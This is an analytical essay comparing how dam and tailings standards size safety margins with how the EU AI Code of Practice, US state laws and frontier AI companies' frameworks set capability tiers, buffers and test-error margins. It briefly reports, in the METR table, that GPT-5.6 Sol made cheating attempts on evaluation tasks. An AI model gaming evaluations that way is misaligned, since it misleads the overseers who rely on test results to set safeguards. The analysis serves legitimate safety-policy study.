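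FEMA wants agencies to abandon mixtures like the Canadian rule of going a third or two thirds of the way to the probable maximum flood. It quotes a 1985 National Research Council committee, which objected that such a mixture "permits no direct evaluation of the relative degree of safety provided". The Canadian guidelines of 2013 added an alternative that avoids this problem. Its starting point is a return period of 2,475 years for the High class and 10,000 years for the top two classes, for both floods and earthquakes.

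The tailings standard gives a return period for every class. An owner may use the probable maximum flood for the top class only if it is at least as large as the 10,000-year flood. Adams (2020), in *A global, standard approach to tailings, finally!*, points out that owners of many existing dams designed for a "maximum" storm now have to check whether that storm meets this condition. After a mine closes for good, dams in every class have to meet the 10,000-year criteria, because the waste will stay there indefinitely. Even a dam that meets them has about a 10 per cent chance of facing a larger flood over 1,000 years.

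MiningWatch Canada, a campaign group, objects that the strictest criteria apply only to dams that could kill about 100 people or more. It supports guidelines that would apply the probable maximum flood and the maximum credible earthquake wherever a failure could kill anyone, much as American rules do for floods. Under the tailings standard, the design event for a dam that could kill just over 100 people is only four times rarer than for one that could kill 10. If the chance of failure fell in the same proportion, the expected number of deaths would still more than double.

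Mining companies report substantial progress in applying the standard. *GISTM gaining traction* (Haripersad, 2026) cites figures from the industry group ICMM, whose members had brought 67 per cent of their 836 tailings facilities into full conformity by November 2025, including more than 80 per cent of those in the two highest classes. It is too early to tell how much compliance with the standard has reduced the number of failures.

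### Rarer events, but the same safety factors

A higher class makes the design event rarer but hardly changes the required factor of safety, which is the resistance to sliding divided by the force that causes it. The Canadian Dam Association gives one set of factors for the slopes of earth dams and one for concrete dams that hold back water by their weight.

| Condition | Earth dam slope | Concrete dam, friction only |
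|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rapid lowering of the reservoir | 1.2–1.3 | – |
| Extreme flood | – | 1.1 |
| After an earthquake | 1.2–1.3 | 1.1 |

None of these values depends on the class. A slope above a city and a slope above empty forest both need a factor of 1.5 in normal operation, although the guidelines say that accepted factors take the consequences of failure into account. The factor depends instead on how rare the load is and how much the engineer knows. If a concrete dam's calculated resistance includes the bond between the concrete and the rock, the factor in normal operation is 2.0 with tests of that bond and 3.0 without them.

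Freeboard, the height between the water and the top of the dam, includes one allowance that falls as the consequence class rises. To leave room for waves during the design flood, the designer assumes a 100-year wind for a low-consequence dam but only a 2-year wind for the top three classes. This is sensible because a severe wind is unlikely to coincide with a flood that is already extremely rare. A smaller wave allowance therefore does not by itself mean a smaller overall safety margin.

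Dams in the higher classes do get more scrutiny. Canadian engineers should analyse dams in the top two classes in more detail. Under the tailings standard, these dams need an independent review board and an outside safety review at least every five years, compared with every ten for the others. As with the graded checks for buildings, the extra scrutiny may catch mistakes that designing for a larger flood would not.

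### A dam that changes class

A hypothetical farm dam stands in an empty valley. The peak flow into its reservoir is 400 cubic metres per second in the 100-year flood, 560 in the 1,000-year flood and 1,300 in the probable maximum flood. Someone then builds houses downstream. The table shows the design flood each set of rules would require as the number of expected deaths grows. The last column treats the dam as a tailings dam and assumes that peak flow rises by 160 cubic metres per second with each tenfold increase in return period.

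| Expected deaths | American rule | Canadian traditional rule | Tailings standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, small losses | 400 | 400 | 450 |
| 8 | 1,300 | 810 | 620 |
| 60 | 1,300 | 1,050 | 670 |
| 300 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 720 |

In America, the design flood more than triples once the first few houses are built downstream, and further building does not raise it. The Canadian rule spreads the same increase over several steps. Under the tailings standard, the total increase in this valley is only 60 per cent.

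Suppose the dam has a simple overflow spillway 40 metres wide, which passes 400 cubic metres per second when the water over its crest is 3.3 metres deep. The flow is proportional to the width and to the depth raised to the power 1.5. If we ignore the water that the reservoir can hold back, the owner would have to widen the spillway to 130 metres or raise the dam by nearly 4 metres to pass the extra flow.

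FEMA warns that widening the spillway or raising the dam can increase the danger. A wider spillway may release more water in moderate floods, which are more common, while a higher dam holds back more water and produces a larger wave if it fails. An analysis of incremental harm might allow a cheaper solution. If a flood of 900 would sweep away the houses even with the dam intact, and a failure would add no significant harm, the owner could design for 900 instead of 1,300.

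FEMA calls this growth in danger "risk creep". Some states exempt older dams from new flood rules. FEMA wants them to stop giving blanket exemptions, because an old dam puts the people downstream in as much danger as a new one. But it does not want every old dam rebuilt, because a new guideline alone may not justify the expense if the owner followed good practice when the dam was built. The regulator should first consider how much danger people are in, and a partial upgrade may remove most of that danger.

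The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* tries to address the problem before construction. A company must either build a new tailings dam to the Extreme criteria or show that it could upgrade the dam to them later. If it chooses the smaller design, it must review the class at least every five years and complete any upgrade within three years. This looks like the better rule for a structure that will outlast its owner, because leaving room for a larger spillway is usually cheap at the design stage and may be impossible once there are houses and roads around the dam.

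### A maximum with no stated probability

The made-up valley also shows why engineers disagree about the probable maximum flood. Its 100-year and 1,000-year floods, 400 and 560, fit the exponential and power-law tails from the theory of margins equally well. Each tenfold increase in return period adds 160 to the flood on the exponential tail and multiplies it by 1.4 on the power-law tail.

| Flood used for design | Return period if each tenfold step adds 160 | Return period if each tenfold step multiplies by 1.4 |
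|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 42 million years | 320,000 years |
| 1,040, after a study lowers the estimate by 20 per cent | 1 million years | 69,000 years |

The owner of a dam designed for the "maximum" therefore can't tell whether its margin is ample or merely good. Cutting the estimate by 20 per cent, which is well within the usual range for site studies, makes a flood that exceeds it about 40 times as likely on one curve and 5 times as likely on the other.

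The margin also varies between regions. FEMA quotes a committee of American civil engineers, who noted in 1988 that a storm producing the probable maximum precipitation is more likely in some parts of the country than in others. They thought this mattered little when engineers used the full flood from such a storm as an upper limit, but a great deal when a rule required a fraction of it, such as half. The Canadian Dam Association says that designing for a supposed physical maximum can create a false sense of safety.

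Older guidance from the National Academies treats the probable maximum flood as the upper range of what a site can experience. In 2024 an Academies committee recommended dropping the idea of a fixed upper limit and defining the probable maximum precipitation as a depth with an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded in a specified climate. With a stated probability, a regulator could compare the margins of two dams and see how a warmer climate changes them.

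But a return period of a million years would still be an extrapolation. The Canadian guidelines say that flood statistics give only an order of magnitude beyond about 500 years, and they discourage simple extrapolation beyond 1,000 years. Geological traces of ancient floods can extend the record, but not to a million years. Stating a probability would at least make that uncertainty visible.

### Limits on estimated risk

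The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that owns many large dams in the American West, began basing its safety decisions mainly on estimated risk in about 1995. Engineers list the ways a dam could fail and, for each one, multiply the yearly probability of the load, the probability that the dam fails under it, and the number of deaths that would result. They then add the results to get the expected number of deaths per year.

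Under Reclamation's guidelines, the case for work on a dam grows stronger the further its total probability of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year or its expected deaths exceed 0.001 a year. The Army Corps of Engineers uses similar values. If a failure could kill more than 1,000 people, the Corps also calls for an official review of the dam's benefits and risks, even if the estimated risk is low. In 2013, according to FEMA, the Corps still did not allow engineers to choose a design flood by risk analysis.

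The Canadian Dam Association suggests that the yearly probability of N or more deaths should be below 1 in (1,000 × N). This rule has an exponent of 1, like CIRIA's. The risk to the most exposed resident should also be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Even when a dam meets these limits, the owner must keep reducing the risk until going further would cost grossly more than it is worth, or until the risk is one-hundredth of the limit. Where more than 100 lives are at stake, the association says the goal should reflect society's aversion to large disasters, but it gives no figure for this.

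Suppose 100 people now live below the farm dam. A flood gives some warning, so a failure during one would kill 15. Water could also wash soil out from inside the dam on a calm day, and that failure would kill 60. This example uses the heavier-tailed curve and assumes that any flood larger than the spillway can pass destroys the dam. The large spillway in the table passes the probable maximum flood of 1,300. The medium one passes only 900, but the owner also adds a filter, a layer of graded sand and gravel that keeps the soil in place.

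| Design | Yearly chance of failure in a flood | Yearly chance of failure by internal erosion | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dam | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.15 |
| Large spillway | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.003 |
| Medium spillway and filter | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.0009 |

With the large spillway, the dam meets the American class rule but exceeds the limit on expected deaths by a factor of three. It also fails the Canadian test, which limits the chance of a failure that kills 60 people to 1 in 60,000 a year. With the medium spillway and a filter, the dam meets both limits. The average resident's risk would be below 1 in 10,000 with either design, so only the limit on the number of deaths distinguishes them.

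The main argument for estimating risk is that it directs money to the most dangerous weakness, whereas a class rule requires the owner to spend it all on flood protection. The Canadian Dam Association makes the same criticism of the traditional approach, saying it can favour expensive protection against extreme floods and earthquakes when cheaper work would improve safety as much.

The least reliable figure is the 1 in 20,000 for internal erosion, which in practice would come largely from expert judgment. If the true figure were 1 in 200,000, the large spillway alone would pass both tests. The association admits that engineers cannot readily determine a dam's probability of failure with present knowledge. The difficulty grows with the number of people downstream, since a failure that would kill 1,000 must have a yearly probability below 1 in a million, and no one can check such a number against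 experience. Many regulators also lack the staff to review these studies, so FEMA suggests requiring owners to hire independent experts.

### Failures that the design flood did not address

The Canadian guidelines list overtopping, in which water flows over the top of the dam, as the most common way for earth dams to fail, so floods deserve much of the attention they get in dam design. But internal erosion is the second most common, and designing for a larger flood does little to prevent it.

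Oroville Dam in California, the tallest in the United States, was designed to pass a very large flood. In February 2017 its main spillway broke up at a flow far below its design capacity. Water under pressure had entered through cracks and joints in the concrete and lifted part of the slab. The flow then tore a huge hole in the chute and the ground beneath it. Operators reduced the releases to limit the damage, so the reservoir rose and spilled over the emergency spillway for the first time. A small fraction of the flow planned for that spillway eroded the hillside below it back towards the concrete crest. The authorities ordered about 188,000 people to evacuate, fearing that the crest would collapse and release a wall of water.

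The Oroville dam held, and the flood killed nobody. But the safety margin can be much smaller than it appears even when a dam's class sets the right design flood. Oroville's capacity was calculated assuming sound concrete and sound rock, and doubling the design flood would not have corrected either assumption.

Risk analysis would have helped only if someone had put the weak slab on the list of possible failures, because a failure mode missing from the list adds nothing to the estimated risk. Experts had reviewed the dam's failure modes several times before 2017 without recognising how serious this one was.

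The tailings dam at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed in January 2019 without an earthquake or extreme flood, killing about 270 people. The waste inside it suddenly lost its strength and flowed like a liquid. The tailings standard, written after that disaster, requires engineers to guard against such sudden failures with conservative design, whatever the trigger. This differs from designing for a rarer flood or earthquake, because engineers assume the strength will be lost and check whether the dam would still stand. The standard leaves the size of this margin to the engineers and does not specify how much larger it should be where more people live downstream.

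## What AI safety rules and company frameworks say about margins

Like the tailings standard, the European Union's rules for the most capable AI models require a safety margin but let the company decide its size. Neither these rules nor the main American state laws nor the leading AI companies' policies explicitly require a larger margin where the possible harm is worse. They mostly use severity to set how strong a company's safeguards must be once its model becomes dangerous enough.

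### The European margin

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts, whose chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

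The chapter requires every company to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, Measure 4.1 requires the company to define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be one that the company's present model has not reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin", and may proceed only if it is.

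The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The source of the risk may change, for example if the model improves after testing. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because the testers did not draw out the model's full abilities. The safeguards may also fail, for example if users bypass them.

A made-up example shows how a company might turn this into a number. Suppose its cyber tier begins where a model can solve half of the hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. If the length of problem its models can solve doubles every four months, and the company fully assesses them every six months, that length grows by a factor of about 2.8 between assessments. The company should therefore act once a model can solve half of the problems that take an expert 2.8 hours (8 ÷ 2.8). If the tests might also understate the model's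 ability by a factor of 1.5, it should act at 1.9 hours.

This calculation does not include the severity of a cyberattack, so with the same growth and test error, a tier for weapons that could kill millions would get the same margin.

Measure 4.1 may require more, depending on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the measure lists appropriateness separately from the uncertainties. A regulator could therefore argue that a margin appropriate for a pandemic must be larger than one appropriate for a lesser disaster. But the chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, without specifying how margins should change with severity. The chapter's principle of proportionality mainly concerns how closely companies examine and document a risk. A company could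 reasonably reject the stricter reading.

Companies would also lack a common unit for severity. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may express the result as a word such as "moderate" or "critical". Two companies could call the same risk "critical", choose very different margins, and both claim to follow the Code.

The drafters did set numerical deadlines by type of harm in the rules for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadlines don't strictly follow severity, since a breach that kills nobody must be reported sooner than a death. But they show that the drafters were willing to use fixed numbers, at least when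 the event has already happened and nobody has to estimate its probability.

### Who sees the margin

Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, why the risks of its model are acceptable. The report must include details of the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

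The AI Office receives the whole report, except for redactions required by national security law. The company publishes a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office could therefore compare the margins of several companies, but outside researchers usually lack the information to do so.

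The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set as covering safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such inquiries could eventually show what margin the AI Office considers adequate, but they had not produced a public figure by late November.

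Guidance has mostly addressed other parts of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the rules on who within a company is responsible for risk. It recommends priorities and a detailed checklist for dividing those responsibilities. A similar report on Measure 4.1 could explain how to combine the three uncertainties and whether severity matters.

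The guidance closest to the subject concerns "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company relax its limits if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model, on the grounds that another one adds little danger. At a meeting with the Code's signatories in July 2026, the AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that the office attached strict requirements for evidence and procedure. These conditions limit how far competition can reduce a safety margin, but they don't establish how large the margin should be in the first place.

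In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that companies still partly define safety by their own criteria, which are hard to compare. Companies decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and the rules do not require them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. For margins, it could show how much each company allows for future improvement, test error and safeguard failures.

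### Tiers, safeguards and buffers

The severity of a potential failure can affect where a company's policy sets its tiers, how strong the safeguards are at each tier, and how far below a tier the company begins to act. This last distance, the buffer, is equivalent to a structure's safety margin.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a policy based on the Code might handle all three. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote it for a hypothetical company and does not present it as an ideal. The chemical and biological tier covers models that could greatly help non-experts make weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. METR suggests a possible further tier for models that could bring experts up to the level of a leading state weapons programme.

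The example has stricter safeguards for weapons than for hacking. Before releasing a model that reaches the cyber tier, the company must do its best to train the model to refuse harmful requests. For the weapons tier, the refusals must be robust, and testers must spend thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a single method that defeats them generally. The example does not grade its buffer by tier in this way. METR repeats the Code's list of uncertainties and would apply margins "based on uncertainty levels".

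The policies of the three leading companies follow much the same pattern. All three companies have signed the Code.

| Company | Tiers | Safeguards at graver tiers | Buffer before a tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons, then novel ones | Stronger | No fixed size |
| OpenAI | High, then Critical | Stronger, and required earlier | No fixed size |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, with two steps for automated AI research | Tighter security at the higher step | Alert threshold, with no general size |

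OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the clearest grading by severity. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one rated Critical could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both levels require adequate safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. Requiring safeguards earlier gives some extra protection against the graver danger, but it does not make OpenAI declare a model Critical any sooner, so the distance to the limit stays the same.

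Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. The threshold for novel weapons concerns help to more capable groups and damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The thresholds differ in severity, but the policy does not require a larger safety margin before the more severe one.

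The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has separate levels for models that substantially accelerate AI research and models that could fully automate it. The second level calls for tighter security against theft. The company also sets an alert threshold for its tests, to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. It needs this threshold because of the time between tests, as in the hacking example, and not because of the harm the model could do.

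### Buffers that once had numbers

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came closest to setting a numerical safety factor. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic would test a model at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to design the tests to give warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that just failed to trigger the warning at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

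Nearly all of this buffer therefore covered the interval between tests, leaving only a factor of 1.5 for other errors. Anthropic aimed for the same sixfold buffer whatever the danger, which is like a building code using the same safety factor for barns and hospitals.

The 2024 revision dropped the factor of six. It kept a fourfold increase in effective compute as one trigger for a full assessment, along with six months' worth of improvements to a finished model. Anthropic would then judge whether the model was far enough from the threshold, allowing for likely progress before the next assessment. The third version, in force since February 2026, relies on regular risk reports and drops the earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause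 if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical rules. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further tuning. These testing intervals determine how large a buffer has to be, though they are not buffers themselves. Later versions of both frameworks replaced the intervals with more flexible rules.

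One likely reason is that effective compute became a poorer guide to danger. Better tools or more time to reason can make a model much more capable with little extra training. A sixfold buffer would then look precise without giving a known amount of protection. The written judgments that replaced it can draw on more evidence, but they make it much harder to see whether a company has reduced its safety margin.

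### Two decisions in 2026

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can keep a safety margin without quantifying it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model for cyberattacks and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

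A company that acts when it cannot rule out a danger is using a cautious estimate of the model's ability instead of its best estimate. Engineers do much the same when they design with a strength that 95 per cent of specimens exceed. The buffer is then as wide as the uncertainty in the tests, so it shrinks as the tests improve.

METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took a similar approach in 2025, when each decided that its model might have reached the company's biological threshold and introduced the matching safeguards. OpenAI did the same in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks. It therefore took the same precaution at High as at Critical, although the harm at Critical is much greater.

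A company could scale this kind of buffer with severity by requiring more certainty before it rules out the more severe tier. If the errors in its tests follow a bell curve, being 95 per cent sure that a model is below a limit requires a test result 1.6 standard deviations below it, and being 99.9 per cent sure requires 3.1, nearly twice as much. OpenAI's framework does not state a confidence level for either tier.

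Anthropic faced a closer decision about biological weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. These statements can both be true, because helping a capable group use known methods is different from helping it create something far worse than past disasters. But telling the two apart depends on expert judgment, and a threshold defined by novelty has no obvious scale for measuring how close the model came. Developers would need a better way to measure that distance before they could set a margin that grows with severity.

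### Harm thresholds in American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

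California requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Developers may use several tiers but don't have to, and the law sets no margin before a threshold. It puts a model that might contribute to 60 deaths in the same class as one that might start a pandemic. The top American hazard class for dams is just as broad, but it sets a design flood, whereas California leaves the equivalent choice to the developer.

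SB 53 sets shorter reporting deadlines for more dangerous incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's text. Both laws' thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's for severe harm, which starts at thousands of people harmed or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people could be a catastrophe under California law without meeting OpenAI's definition. These figures cannot serve as margins because they determine which harms a rule covers, not how improbable those harms must be.

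### Proposals for graded limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) comes closest to the approach of structural engineers. It distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which set how likely a given amount of harm is allowed to be. A risk threshold might limit how much a model raises the probability that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. It can be stricter for worse outcomes, just as building rules are stricter when a failure could kill more people.

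They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because current estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Building codes use target reliabilities in much the same way, but engineers can calculate a steel beam's reliability reasonably well, whereas estimating deaths from a model's test score is mostly guesswork.

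METR quotes an example risk limit from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*: "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit is a thousand times the 1 in 10,000 yearly failure probability that the Bureau of Reclamation uses for dams, though much damage to infrastructure would be less serious than a dam failure.

It also matters whether such a limit covers one company or all of them. The Code's chairs assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic risk duties under it. If each of five companies had an independent 10 per cent chance of enabling such damage in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 41 per cent. With 15 companies, it would be 79 per cent.

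In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, call more directly for margins. They recommend thresholds with enough room for uncertainty in both the risk estimates and the safeguards. They prefer setting imperfect thresholds now to waiting for better data. Like the Code, they base the margin on uncertainty and propose no scale that links its size to the harm.

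A limit can become stricter with severity while the margin stays the same. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 for an accident that kills 100 people, and 1 in 100,000 for one that kills 10,000. If a company's estimates could be too low by a factor of ten, it should aim for 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The second target is a hundred times stricter than the first, but the margin is a factor of ten in both cases. The larger accident would need a larger margin only if its estimate were less reliable, or if the regulator wanted more certainty that the company was within the limit.

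## Whether margins on AI limits should grow with severity

A limit on an AI model is the level of danger that its developer must not pass, and the margin is how far below that level the developer stops. Few people dispute that limits should be stricter where the possible harm is worse. Whether the margin should also be larger depends on how the regulator or company chose the limit.

### Counting severity twice

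Suppose a regulator sets every limit at the capability where the expected harm per year reaches the same fixed amount. One kind of incident would do 100 times as much harm as another, and the yearly chance of each grows with the square of the model's capability. The limit for the more severe danger must then be a tenth of the other, because a tenth of the capability gives a hundredth of the chance. If a faulty test lets a model exceed either limit by 30 per cent, the expected harm is 1.69 times the permitted amount. The more severe danger therefore does not need a larger margin, and adding one would count severity twice, because the lower limit already accounts for it.

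*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes limits of roughly this kind. For misuse, it starts from expected harm and models how the harm could happen and how the company releases its AI. It derives a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though the numbers have important uncertainties, and it has less data for biological weapons. If regulators adopted such limits, they would have little reason to make the margin grow with severity as well.

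The leading companies' limits differ in that they describe what a model can do without giving a probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0 per cent for expressing its risk tolerance in numbers, as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI's Critical tier for biology covers threats that could kill millions, but the framework does not compare the expected harm from a model just past Critical with that from a model just past High. Missing a Critical model may well be far worse than missing a High one, and if so, a larger margin before Critical would not count severity twice.

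Even when limits are based on expected harm, graver dangers can need a larger margin if the tests for them are less reliable. The larger margin is then due to uncertainty, so a milder danger that was just as hard to measure would need the same margin. Society may also mind one huge loss more than many small losses with the same total. A regulator can build that aversion into the limit, as some building rules do by lowering the permitted probability of failure faster than the number of deaths rises. The limit is a better place for this aversion than the margin because people can see and debate it there.

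Limits and margins are easy to confuse. Raman and colleagues recommend placing the intolerable threshold at roughly the "substantial" level of risk, to leave a margin before the "severe" level. This is sensible, but the size of that margin depends on how far apart the two levels are, which may have little to do with how wrong the tests could be.

### An illustrative margin

The following figures are invented, and no regulator or company uses them. A model becomes dangerous at a capability L, and its developer measures capability with a lognormal error of standard deviation s. About two thirds of the time, the result is within roughly 20 per cent of the truth if s is 0.2, and within a factor of about 1.6 if s is 0.5. The developer stops work when the measured capability reaches L/m. A miss happens when the model is really at L but the test puts it below L/m, and the chance of that is

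P = Φ(−ln(m)/s)

This is the formula used earlier for structures, with the error of the test replacing the uncertainty in load and strength. The margin needed is m = exp(zs), where z is 2.33 for a 1 per cent chance of a miss and 3.72 for a 0.01 per cent chance. The table also applies each margin to the earlier example of a cyber tier that begins with problems taking an expert eight hours.

| Test error s | Margin m, 1% chance of a miss | Margin m, 0.01% chance | Stopping point, 1% | Stopping point, 0.01% |
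|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.59 | 2.10 | 5.0 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 6.42 | 2.5 hours | 1.2 hours |

Making a miss 100 times less likely takes about a third more margin with the better test and twice the margin with the worse one. A developer with the better test can meet the strict standard with a smaller margin than a developer with the worse test needs for the lenient standard. Improving the test may therefore be the most efficient way to protect against the most serious dangers.

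The main drawback of a margin is lost time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that leading models can complete has doubled every four months. At that rate, the stricter standard would require stopping about 1.6 months earlier with the better test and four months earlier with the worse one.

If a 1 per cent chance of a miss is right for the lesser danger, and each month of delay is equally bad for both, the stricter standard of 0.01 per cent is right for a danger where a miss does about 67 times as much harm. This ratio is the same for both tests, but it applies only if the limits do not already reflect the difference in harm.

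These margins cover only the error of the test, and not the other uncertainties that the European Code lists.

### What METR's intervals show

METR's published measurements give some idea of how large s is for real models. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR publishes a 95 per cent interval with each estimate. If the error is lognormal, s is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound, divided by 3.92.

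The table's row for earlier models uses a rule of thumb from an article METR published in January 2026, that METR's intervals had usually extended a factor of two in each direction. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR first measured in December 2025, come from the same article. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR's June 2026 evaluation.

| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | s | Margin, 1% | Margin, 0.01% |
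|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical earlier model | – | A factor of 2 each way | 0.35 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 0.62 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.53 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.73 | 56 | 620 |

Under METR's standard scoring, the error for the newer models is close to that of the worse test in the example and to the dispersion of 0.6 that ASCE 7 uses for building collapse in earthquakes. The upper bound for GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.5 times the estimate, while the lower bound is less than half of it. The upper half of the interval matters more because the dangerous mistake is to underestimate a model. Using that half alone raises the margins for this model to about 4.5 and 11.

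These intervals widened as models approached the end of METR's task set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

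### Errors outside the intervals

METR calculates its intervals by repeating the estimate many times, each time with a new random selection of task families, tasks and attempts. The intervals therefore measure how much the result depends on which of about 230 tasks are included. When METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set in January 2026, the new values were generally within the old intervals, which suggests that the intervals cover this part of the error reasonably well.

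A March 2026 METR analysis examines what the intervals leave out, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example. Excluding the tasks that anyone can read online lowered the model's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The estimate also depends on the curve METR fits to the results. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better.

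The human times used in the measure are also uncertain. About 80 per cent of individual timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. Those errors correspond to an s of 0.78 for one timing and 1.05 for one estimate, though they partly cancel over many tasks. After a rough correction for these errors, and with the public tasks excluded, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 5 hours 20 minutes.

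Most of these changes lower the estimates for recent models but keep them within the published intervals. This is reassuring for safety, because a test that overstates a model's ability leads the developer to stop too early rather than too late.

The more serious problem is that a model's horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to its other abilities. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that models manage much shorter tasks in those companies' real work than on benchmarks. Newsroom America reports that METR's new tasks include designing tests for AI models, and that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. A regulator ultimately cares whether a model could help someone cause a disaster, and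 METR's intervals don't include the error in inferring that from a software test.

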